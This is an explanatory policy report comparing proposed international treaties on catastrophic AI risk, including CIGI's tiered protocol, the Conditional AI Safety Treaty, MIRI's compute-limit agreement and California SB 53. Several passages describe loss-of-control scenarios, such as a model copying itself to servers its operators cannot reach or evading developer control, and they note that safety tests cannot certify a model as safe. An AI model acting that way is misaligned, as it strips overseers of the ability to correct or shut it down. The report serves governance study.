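# An international protocol on public safety and security risks from AI: scope, verification and enforcement

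## Treaties, protocols and the agreements that exist now

An international protocol on public safety and security risks from AI would be a treaty in which states accept specific duties to prevent AI from causing large-scale death, injury or destruction. Its proponents are mainly concerned with two dangers. One is weaponization, the deliberate use of AI to cause such harm, for example in a biological attack or cyberattack. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The protocol would leave other issues, such as discrimination and employment, for later. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian institute, published the fullest version of the idea in 2024. Supporters argue that states could agree on a narrow treaty sooner than a general one. Treaty history and the US-China talks of autumn 2026 both offer some evidence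 on that claim.

The case for an international rule starts with harm that crosses borders. Suppose a company in one country trains a model that can guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus. Somebody uses it, and people fall ill in a second country. The second country's government had no say in whether the company trained the model, how the company tested it or whether it went on sale, and perhaps nobody there knew the model existed. Even if that government had banned the model at home, its people would still have caught the virus.

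### Framework conventions and their protocols

The word "protocol" comes from a two-step way of making treaties that states have used mostly for the environment. They first conclude a framework convention, which sets shared aims, principles and procedures, and leave specific duties to later treaties called protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, explains that framework conventions normally have a clause on objectives, some broad commitments, and provisions for standing bodies such as a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties (the states bound by the agreement). The broad commitments are vague but binding once the convention is in force. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the example of the ozone layer. States agreed on the Vienna Convention for its protection in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol, on the substances that deplete it, in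 1987.

This order is awkward for anyone who wants the narrow text first, because a protocol normally needs a parent convention. States can get around this by adopting a convention and a protocol together. They can also write detailed duties on one issue into the convention itself and leave the rest for later, as they did in the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which has detailed rules on transport but left liability to a later protocol. Villalobos and Maas favour this hybrid for AI, with a wide scope and specific obligations on the issues where states already converge, because they think a convention without such obligations could easily prove ineffective. Or states can conclude a free-standing treaty and call it a protocol, since an instrument's title normally does not affect its legal force.

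Most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention, so a government that wanted only the safety duties would have to join the convention as well.

### How a state becomes bound

A state usually has to ratify a treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by it. To ratify, the government takes the text through its own constitutional procedure (in the United States, two thirds of the senators present must vote for it) and then deposits a formal document confirming that the state accepts the treaty. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) makes clear that a state that has ratified the main treaty must ratify an optional protocol separately. A state that did not sign at the outset can often accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

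Even a ratified treaty does not bind states until it enters into force, which usually happens when a set number of them have ratified it. Even then, under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that governs other treaties, it creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent. In the case of the virus, a treaty between the injured country and fifty others would do little good if the country where the company works had stayed out.

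A political declaration is much easier to get than a treaty, since governments can issue one at the end of a meeting without a vote at home. They often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations and taking on no legal duty. But a declaration is legally binding if the parties meant it to be. The 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty.

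Voluntary commitments by companies are weaker in a different way, because other states have no legal right to hold a developer to its promise. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a current American example, an executive order of June 2, 2026, under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before release. The order expressly states that it does not create any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. It also does not specify what officials should look for during that time, beyond deciding whether a model falls under the order.

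Domestic law binds companies, and a legislature can back it with penalties. The European Union's AI Act is the largest example. But lawmakers can also change such a law without asking anyone abroad, and in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for "high-risk" systems by 16 months. A party to a treaty cannot change the terms alone, though it can usually withdraw, often at fairly short notice.

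### The systems, and the three jobs of an agreement

The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at any given time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. It is a rough measure of the model's size and likely ability. Training produces model weights, a computer file of billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge, often after removing its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies.

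AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain founded one in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Tanner and colleagues, it signed agreements to evaluate models before deployment with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

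Suppose the company with the virus model works in a country that has joined a protocol. Reporting means that the company tells its government what it has trained, how much compute it used, and that the model gave useful help with a pathogen in tests. The government then informs the other parties. Verification means that someone else checks whether the report is true. Foreign experts might repeat the pathogen tests or compare the declared compute with the data center's records. Enforcement is the response if they find a violation, such as a second, larger model that the company trained and didn't report. The home government might fine the company and order it to secure the weights. If the government does nothing, other parties might stop selling the country AI chips.

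A state can file reports on time for years under an agreement that gives nobody the right to check those reports.

### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit held by the British government at Bletchley Park. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and mentioned both misuse and problems of control, the two dangers that a protocol would address. They also resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies and meet again.

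Villalobos and Maas place the declaration among the "soft-law" initiatives of those years, and it imposes very few legal obligations. No government promised to report a training run, admit an inspector or halt a project that looked dangerous. The declaration is good evidence that the United States and China could agree on a description of the problem in 2023, but weaker evidence that they would accept shared obligations.

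### The Council of Europe's convention

The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) calls the convention the first binding international treaty on AI, but as of late October 2026 it was not yet binding on anyone.

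As of October 23, 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: the European Union and 20 states, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on May 15, 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, and takes effect a little over three months after that condition is met. If it were met on January 10, 2027, the convention would take effect on May 1.

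The convention's rules for private companies are loose. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, which includes most frontier development, a party must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it states its choice in a declaration. Norway has chosen the full obligations, and the EU will apply them through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that this lack of clarity makes the law hard to predict in a field where private firms play such a large part.

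According to Hoxtell's account of the negotiations, which draws on interviews, American officials pushed for rules on public uses alone because they had no comprehensive domestic law on AI to work from and did not want to get ahead of Congress. Canada, Japan and Britain backed them on flexibility. The European Commission and many EU governments cared more about wide participation than about a demanding text. They could accept a weaker text because the EU's own AI Act, then still taking shape, was going to set stricter rules for their own market anyway. So the negotiators accepted weaker duties on companies to attract more countries. Two years later, 20 states had signed and none had ratified, though the signatories may still ratify.

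The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Opinio Juris calls this a blanket exemption, which is slightly too strong, because the text says it is understood that such activities will respect international law and democratic institutions. But each state would judge for itself whether its activities do. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

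These provisions would impose few firm duties on states in the case of the virus model. While the company is developing it, the convention mostly does not apply, although the parties should exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research. If a defence ministry is developing it, the convention does not apply at all. Once the company releases the model, the home state has a general duty to identify and reduce risks to human rights, and mass death is arguably such a risk. The state must require testing before release only "where appropriate". Villalobos and Maas find that the convention focuses less on the risks of more advanced models and mostly repeats obligations that states already had.

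The convention's procedures are equally light. Each party must report to the conference of the parties on how it has applied the convention to public bodies and companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Each party must also set up its own independent oversight body, but there are no foreign inspectors. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can withdraw on a little over three months' notice. Amendments take effect only after every party has accepted them, which is slow for a technology that changes within months.

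States might be able to attach a safety protocol to this convention, since its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. But as a non-member that took no part in the negotiations, China can join the convention only after it enters into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously consent to invite it. If a protocol followed the usual rule and admitted only parties to the parent treaty, China would have to join the convention first. The convention's exclusion of defence would be a further difficulty for any protocol concerned with weaponization.

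### The UN Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The General Assembly had created it to carry out a commitment in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. Its four themes were safe, secure and trustworthy AI; AI's opportunities and implications; the gap between countries with and without the technology; and human rights and oversight.

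The six months of consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. Since only governments can ratify a treaty, a safety protocol confined to catastrophic risk may struggle to win support because many of them may think it does not address their main priority.

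A separate UN scientific panel of 40 members presented its first report in Geneva. It found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising its evidence.

The dialogue created no duty to report a dangerous model and no means of checking or stopping one. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues convened later in July, several experts viewed the dialogue broadly favourably and some saw it as a first real chance for poorer countries to shape the rules, but others thought its discussion had stayed abstract. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the dialogue is mandated to hold one more session, in New York in May 2027.

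## What three draft agreements would require of states

Researchers outside government have drafted the kinds of duties that governments have so far avoided, and three of their drafts differ considerably in strictness. CIGI's 2024 protocol would sort AI systems by risk and set different rules for each level. The 2025 Conditional AI Safety Treaty, from a nonprofit called the Existential Risk Observatory, would let companies keep building large models until a government institute judged one too dangerous. A November 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would ban the training of new frontier models from the start.

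The drafts are also at different stages. CIGI's protocol is an outline in a discussion paper, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty is a list of recommended provisions. Only MIRI's team wrote full articles that diplomats could begin to amend.

### CIGI's protocol

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a parent convention and lists nine possible protocols to it, on subjects such as access to AI tools, the sharing of economic gains and military uses of AI. It calls for states to negotiate the public safety protocol early, because the harms could be very severe and come soon. The protocol's objective is for governments to work together to prevent and reduce severe AI risks to global public safety, chiefly weaponization and loss of control. Loss of control includes somebody developing, by accident or on purpose, an uncontrollable superintelligence,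 meaning an AI system that greatly outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks.

Restrictions under the protocol should be proportionate to risk, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues define as likelihood times severity. On that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths. Restrictions should include a margin of error but do as little damage as possible to innovation, privacy and liberty. Because everyone bears a global risk, a globally representative process should decide whether the benefits justify it.

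The paper suggests three duties for states:

- A state would not allow anyone under its effective control to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised it.
- It would follow and enforce common standards. These might cover risk limits, AI developers, companies that rent out computing power, legal liability and the accreditation of outside safety testers.
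- It would cooperate fully with verification, for example by allowing others to monitor AI facilities.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues present these as options that need more research and discussion. Even so, the duty not to allow dangerous systems would go well beyond the Council of Europe's convention, which lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Under CIGI's protocol, a government would breach the protocol if it let a company build a forbidden system. "Effective control" is also broader than "territory" and would presumably cover a data center on a military base abroad.

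### The four tiers

How much a state had to restrict a system would depend on which of four tiers the system fell into.

Tier one systems pose a negligible risk to global public safety and would face no common restrictions. Each government could choose whether to regulate them, although shared rules on liability might still apply.

Tier two is for systems that pose "manageable" risk. Everyone who develops or uses such a system would need a licence. National authorities could issue the licences but would have to apply common global standards. A developer might have to pass an outside safety evaluation and show that its cybersecurity could stop determined attackers from stealing the model weights. Read literally, the user requirement would mean that every firm with a subscription to a tier-two chatbot needed a licence, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't discuss how that would work.

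Tier three covers systems with "tolerable" risk, a more dangerous category than "manageable" risk. Only an international joint laboratory could develop and run these systems. This is meant to end the competition between companies, and between countries, that can lead them to cut corners on safety.

In tier four the risk is unacceptable, and nobody, including the joint laboratory, could develop the system. The ban would last until new safety and control methods reduced the risk to a tolerable level. The laboratory could then develop the system, but private companies still could not.

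The paper gives no figure for where any tier begins. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want politicians to decide how much risk society should tolerate, and scientists to estimate how much risk a given system poses. For the political decision, they point to other dangerous industries such as nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a plant to be below one in 10,000 per year. Governments could debate a similar limit for AI.

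The scientific estimate is harder because methods for measuring the risk of an AI model are still very immature. Where scientists disagree, the paper recommends that regulators consider a reasonable range of estimates and use the most conservative ones. If estimates of a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe ran from one in a million to one in a thousand, regulators would use one in a thousand. Developers would have a reason to pay for better research, since stronger evidence could move their model to a lower tier.

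This rule could matter more than the tiers. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ widely, so whoever decides which estimates count as reasonable could move a model from the licensing tier to prohibition.

### The five bodies

That decision would fall mainly to a commission of scientific advisers. It would assess the risk of different types of model, using tests of their capabilities and rougher indicators such as training compute. It would revise its assessments as the technology and safety methods changed, and advise the other bodies.

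A council would make the political decisions. It would set the boundaries between tiers, amend the protocol, choose priorities for joint AI development and decide on enforcement. It could also hold deliberative assemblies.

An agency would do most of the daily work. It would write the licensing standards for AI developers, AI users and providers of computing power, and accredit the national bodies that issue licences and carry out audits. In a country without such a body, the agency could license and audit directly. It would also monitor governments and firms, and recommend to member states how to respond to a violation.

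The laboratory would run the only facility allowed to train systems above the limit for licensed development. The council would still have to authorise any such system, on the agency's recommendation, and the likely global benefits would have to justify the project. The laboratory would also do safety research on behalf of all countries.

Finally, an adjudicator would settle disputes between states and hear cases from places that lack suitable laws, such as liability rules. It would report its findings to the council and could recommend remedies or penalties.

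States could set up new institutions for these jobs or adapt existing ones. The council would decide nearly every important question, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave a serious gap by not specifying which states would sit on it or how they would vote. If decisions required unanimity, the United States or China could block moving its own companies' models into a higher tier. If they required only a majority, either country might refuse to join a body that could outvote it on a technology it considers vital.

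### Two futures for the same protocol

Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate the protocol with two simplified futures. In one, AI advances more slowly than expected and researchers make breakthroughs in safety and control. Few systems, if any, could cause a global catastrophe, so national governments would do most of the regulating. International rules would cover the basics, such as cybersecurity to keep criminals from stealing the most powerful models, and limits on the open release of models that could do widespread harm. Few systems, perhaps none, would be reserved for the joint laboratory, and none would be banned.

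In the other future, AI advances quickly and nobody has a reliable way to control it. Licensing authorities would have to stop everyone inside the system from producing dangerous models and deny computing power to anyone outside it. Many of the most advanced models would be too dangerous for a single company or government to build, so only the laboratory could develop them. Even the laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could, in case they escaped human control.

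The real future could fall anywhere between these two, and could move suddenly from one towards the other. For instance, a more efficient training method could let many more people produce a dangerous model. In July 2026, the UN scientific panel found that AI agents were improving quickly while methods of control lagged behind, which suggests that the world is now nearer the second future.

The advantage of this design is that states would not have to agree in advance on which future to expect. But they would have to build everything needed for the worse one, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that much of it does not exist yet. Governments may need to detect how people around the world are using computing power, and many of the technologies for that are not ready. Nobody has settled how much assurance of safety to demand, or who should measure it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also ask whether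 such assurance is technically possible for a technology without precedent.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory first set out its treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024. According to the organization's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the idea builds on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists recommended in *Science*. Under such a commitment, a developer or government agrees in advance to take certain steps if anyone finds a specified dangerous capability in a frontier system.

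*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out provisions for such a treaty. The United States and China would both have to join for it to be effective. Ideally, it would cover private and public developers, and both civilian and military models.

The treaty's rules would apply to any model above a compute threshold, but the paper proposes no number. AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count computing operations. They could also add other measures, since compute is only a rough guide to risk.

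Developers of models above the threshold would face several kinds of audit. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model itself for dangerous capabilities, both during development and at the end, at intervals the institutes approved. Testers would need more access than an ordinary user. In some cases they would examine the model's weights and internal activity, or train it further to see what it could do.

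Other auditors would examine the company. An information security audit would check whether outsiders could steal the weights, source code or training data. A governance audit would look at how the company manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear plants, where its experts review documents and interview employees. Scholefield and colleagues would let accredited private firms audit companies, because these audits are less likely to involve sensitive information and other industries already have established methods for them.

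The treaty would also require cloud companies to check who their customers are and report how much compute each one uses. A government could then notice a large training run that the developer had not disclosed.

Scholefield and colleagues describe the institutes as a network with authority to pause development of a model if they determine that it poses an unacceptable risk. The states in the treaty would be responsible for enforcing the pause, so in practice a government would have to order the company to stop.

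This design relies heavily on government institutes. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. The American institute would then be the main judge of American models. The paper proposes no way to settle a disagreement, for example if the American institute cleared a model that its British counterpart considered dangerous. It was also unclear which body would fill this role for China. When the paper came out in March 2025, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

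The test for a pause is also inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But states must stop development only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If testers have worrying results but can't reach a conclusion, the first standard isn't met, yet states don't have to stop development. This may turn out to be the most common case. The paper would let institutes demand a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk stays below a set limit, but it wouldn't require them to. Requiring every developer to provide one before continuing would mostly close the gap.

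The tests are also weak. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do it isn't necessarily dangerous. It might answer difficult questions about biology and still be of little use to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. Righetti suggests harder tests that would leave policymakers in little doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts. A government that has to halt one of its leading companies would probably want evidence of that quality, which would take time to collect.

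### MIRI's agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from a much more pessimistic view. They think a superintelligence built with methods like today's could well lead to human extinction, and that developers are not on course to solve the problem in time. Experts disagree about how likely extinction is, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance would justify a halt, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to build such a system safely.

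This draft has 15 articles, many of them modelled on arms control treaties. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict which training run would produce such a system, so the draft sets its limits by training compute. The H100 in the table below is an Nvidia chip for AI work.

| Compute | Rule | Scale |
|---|---|---|
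| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed | About a week of work for 16 H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, then approval by US and Chinese inspectors | At the upper end, about two years for the same 16 chips |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with a few exceptions | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Ban, with a few exceptions | Applies to further training of existing models |

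The upper limit is low by current standards. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4 in 2023. The draft would ban any new model that took even a tenth as much compute as GPT-4. People could keep using existing models. Many of those are already public and nobody could recall them, so the draft separately limits post-training to stop developers from making large improvements to existing models.

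A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission first. The developer's government would report the run to a new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, and provide all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would then visit the facility to check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors would have to consent in writing before training began, and either country's inspectors could refuse or ask for changes. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

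During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model. If it saw worrying abilities or behaviour, it could order a pause for that run or a class of similar runs. It could also make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and some of these could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

The United States and China would control the system. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them, and an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed. A country such as France or India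 would have to give up frontier training and accept rules that two foreign governments could rewrite. Scher and colleagues think the council might expand, and they expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states. That seems optimistic for countries with their own AI industries.

To make the limits enforceable, each state would have 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips into facilities open to inspection. The rule would apply to any group with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

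### The limits on research

Limits on compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could use 10²² FLOP to match a model that once took 10²⁴. A model covered by the ban when the agreement began would then need no approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven.

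The draft therefore also restricts some research. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each type of restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent prohibited research and could not help anyone else do it, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

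Restricting research is the most intrusive part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is controversial and normally a bad idea. But their calculation shows that any fixed compute threshold becomes weaker each year unless somebody lowers it or slows the research, which is a problem for all three drafts. CIGI's commission and the safety institutes could lower their thresholds, but they would then have to supervise more and more developers with smaller and smaller computers.

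### What MIRI's authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in the technology. They also acknowledge that industry and financial markets would lose money, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and to concentrate chips in a few places. They argue, however, that a race to superintelligence would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the technology.

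Scher and colleagues believe the plan would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it when it was written, but that advances in AI could undermine it. The monitoring relies on frontier AI needing thousands of specialised chips, and would miss a method that needed far fewer. The draft also leaves existing chips in working order, so a country that abandoned the agreement might be able to restart quickly. Its controls apply mainly to training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence through ordinary use. If models could do that, inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for, which is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement is now less secure.

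The drafters call the numbers best guesses. They would have preferred to limit models by ability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. MIRI does not expect states to adopt it in one step and outlines a gradual path. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Later they would warn each other of major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.

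### One training run under each agreement

Suppose a British company plans to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Britain, the United States and China are all parties to whichever agreement is in force. Halfway through training, tests show that the model can guide a person with little expertise through making a dangerous virus.

Under CIGI's protocol, if the commission's assessment put models of this kind in the licensing tier, the company would need a licence from a British authority accredited by the agency before it could start. The virus result would then call for a new assessment. If the model moved up to tier three, the company would have to stop, and only the joint laboratory could continue the work, with the council's permission. If it moved to tier four, nobody could continue. The British government would have to enforce either outcome. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe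 no emergency procedure, so it is unclear what the company could do while the commission reviewed the evidence. If the commission had been more cautious at the outset, the company might never have received a licence.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the company could begin training without a finding that the model was safe. If the run was above the threshold, Britain's AI Security Institute would have to approve a timetable for testing, so the company would need to contact it early. Any cloud provider involved would report the compute. After the virus result, the institute would decide whether the risk was unacceptable, and if so, the British government would have to make the company pause. The American and Chinese institutes might see the results and object, but the provisions give them no clear power to overrule a British decision to let training continue. The provisions also don't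 specify what the company would have to show before resuming.

Under MIRI's agreement, the run would be illegal because it is 50 times over the compute limit, so the virus result would never arise. If the company went ahead without authorisation, the other parties would presume that it was trying to create superintelligence, whatever it said about its plans, and Britain would be in breach for allowing the run. The company could propose a run a thousand times smaller, at 5 × 10²² FLOP. Britain would then send the code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors would travel to the British facility. If either country's inspectors refused approval, the run could not start, even if the British government supported it.

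MIRI's draft is the strictest overall, but CIGI's could cover some dangerous models that MIRI's would not. Suppose the company instead used less than 10²² FLOP to make a small model specialised for designing viruses. MIRI's draft would require no report or approval, because it is meant to prevent superintelligence and deliberately leaves out narrow applications. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would probably not cover the model either, unless the safety institutes had added a measure other than compute. CIGI's tiers are based on risk, so its protocol could cover the model whatever its size, but only if someone detected it.

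### Whether restriction is the starting point

For frontier models, the drafts differ mainly in what they allow when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. MIRI's agreement prohibits large training runs unless the technical body makes an exception, while the Conditional AI Safety Treaty allows them, with audits, until an institute finds an unacceptable risk.

The best argument for starting with a ban is that a finding of danger may come too late. A test can reveal a dangerous ability only once the model has it, and by then somebody could steal the weights. Pausing training would not stop anyone from using a stolen copy. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones. Testers also can't certify that a model is safe, so a treaty that waits for them to find a danger will let some dangerous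 models through.

On the other hand, a ban would be a burden whether or not the danger was real. The public has used models above MIRI's limit since 2023, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale the draft is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that they chose a low limit to leave room for better algorithms, which will make future models of the same size more capable. That is reasonable, but governments would have to give up models now because of what similar amounts of compute might produce later.

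A conditional treaty also has a political advantage. Governments that disagree about the danger could all sign it, because a government that thinks the risk is low would expect few or no pauses. Governments would have to share MIRI's alarm before signing its agreement. But a conditional treaty would only postpone the argument until an institute reported that a leading company's model was too dangerous. The company's own government would then have to act on the report, to its considerable disadvantage, while its rivals carried on with their models.

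A government could not tell from CIGI's paper how tightly the protocol would restrict frontier models. If the commission found that most of them posed a manageable risk, companies would continue under licence. If it took the most pessimistic estimates seriously, as the paper's rule on scientific disagreement suggests, many of the same models would go to the joint laboratory or fall under the ban.

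## Which harms count as public safety and security risks

CIGI's protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to global public safety, so its drafters would first have to decide which harms count. A definition can name certain kinds of harm, such as deaths from a biological weapon. It can set a minimum size, such as a number of casualties or an amount of financial loss. It can also require that the harm cross a border, because other states can then claim a say in how the risk is controlled.

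Each test excludes different harms. A self-driving car that kills two people causes direct physical harm, but on too small a scale to count. A worldwide fall in wages would be large and would cross borders, but it would not directly kill or injure anyone. A government that used AI to jail its opponents would do grave harm, but mostly inside its own borders.

A border test that counted only harm spreading from one country to another would miss some attacks that use a foreign company's model. Suppose a man uses such a model to poison the reservoir of his own city. He and his victims live in the same country, but their government has no authority over the company that made the model. Cass-Beggs and colleagues look for problems that one government cannot deal with effectively or legitimately by itself, and that criterion would include this attack.

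### CIGI's chart of scope and severity

Cass-Beggs and colleagues plot 18 AI risks by scope and severity. Scope ranges from a single person to the whole world, and severity from "adaptable" harms that people may hardly notice to "fatal" ones that cause death or damage beyond recovery. AI spam is among the mildest. The paper concentrates on weaponization and loss of control because both could be global and extremely severe, killing millions or even billions of people.

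The paper adds that every society wants to avoid mass death, so states may find it somewhat easier to agree on these dangers than on others.

The chart also includes automated warfare and "AI-enabled totalitarianism", so the short list doesn't follow from the chart alone. The paper's appendix describes wars that AI systems direct too fast for anyone to understand or control, and oppressive governments that nobody may be able to remove. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention further catastrophes in a note, such as a sudden collapse after societies have automated too many decisions. They chose weaponization and loss of control as "particularly clear and important", and assigned military uses, concentration of power and manipulation to separate protocols. The choice therefore rests partly on a judgement about what states could agree on soon. That is sensible for a treaty, but the harms left out are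 not necessarily smaller.

### Weaponization and loss of control as legal terms

Whether something counts as weaponization depends on intent. If a laboratory used AI to design a virus for vaccine research and the virus escaped, thousands of people might die even though nobody had misused anything. Drafters could include such cases by covering accidents with dangerous materials as well as attacks.

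Whether an AI system is out of control depends partly on whose control is meant. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer no longer controls that copy, but the thieves do. If a company publishes the weights, nobody can shut down every copy, although each user can still turn off their own. The clearest case of loss of control is a model that copies itself to servers its operators can't reach and keeps working there. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also describe a gradual version, in which AI systems do people's jobs faster and more cheaply until people are in charge of very little. A legal duty to prevent this would be hard to write, because there may be no single act that a government could forbid.

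### California's "catastrophic risk"

American and European rules already contain definitions that drafters could borrow, and California's is the more precise. In *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law firm Goodwin calls the state's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, the first in the country on frontier AI safety.

The enacted text, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

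- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

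Any casualty threshold is somewhat arbitrary. An earlier draft of the law set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of its definition of catastrophic risk. Fifty casualties is also a very low threshold for a treaty motivated by concern about millions of deaths. A much higher threshold, though, would cover only disasters of a kind AI has never caused, and governments would have little experience to help them judge whether a model could cause such a disaster.

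The condition about human oversight would be a bigger problem in a treaty than in California law. If a criminal personally directs a model through an attack on hospital computers and 60 patients die, the incident doesn't meet California's definition, because a person was in charge throughout. This gap may not matter much in California, where other laws already punish the criminal. But weaponization usually involves a person giving the orders, so a protocol that copied this wording would miss most AI-assisted cyberattacks.

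### The EU's "systemic risks"

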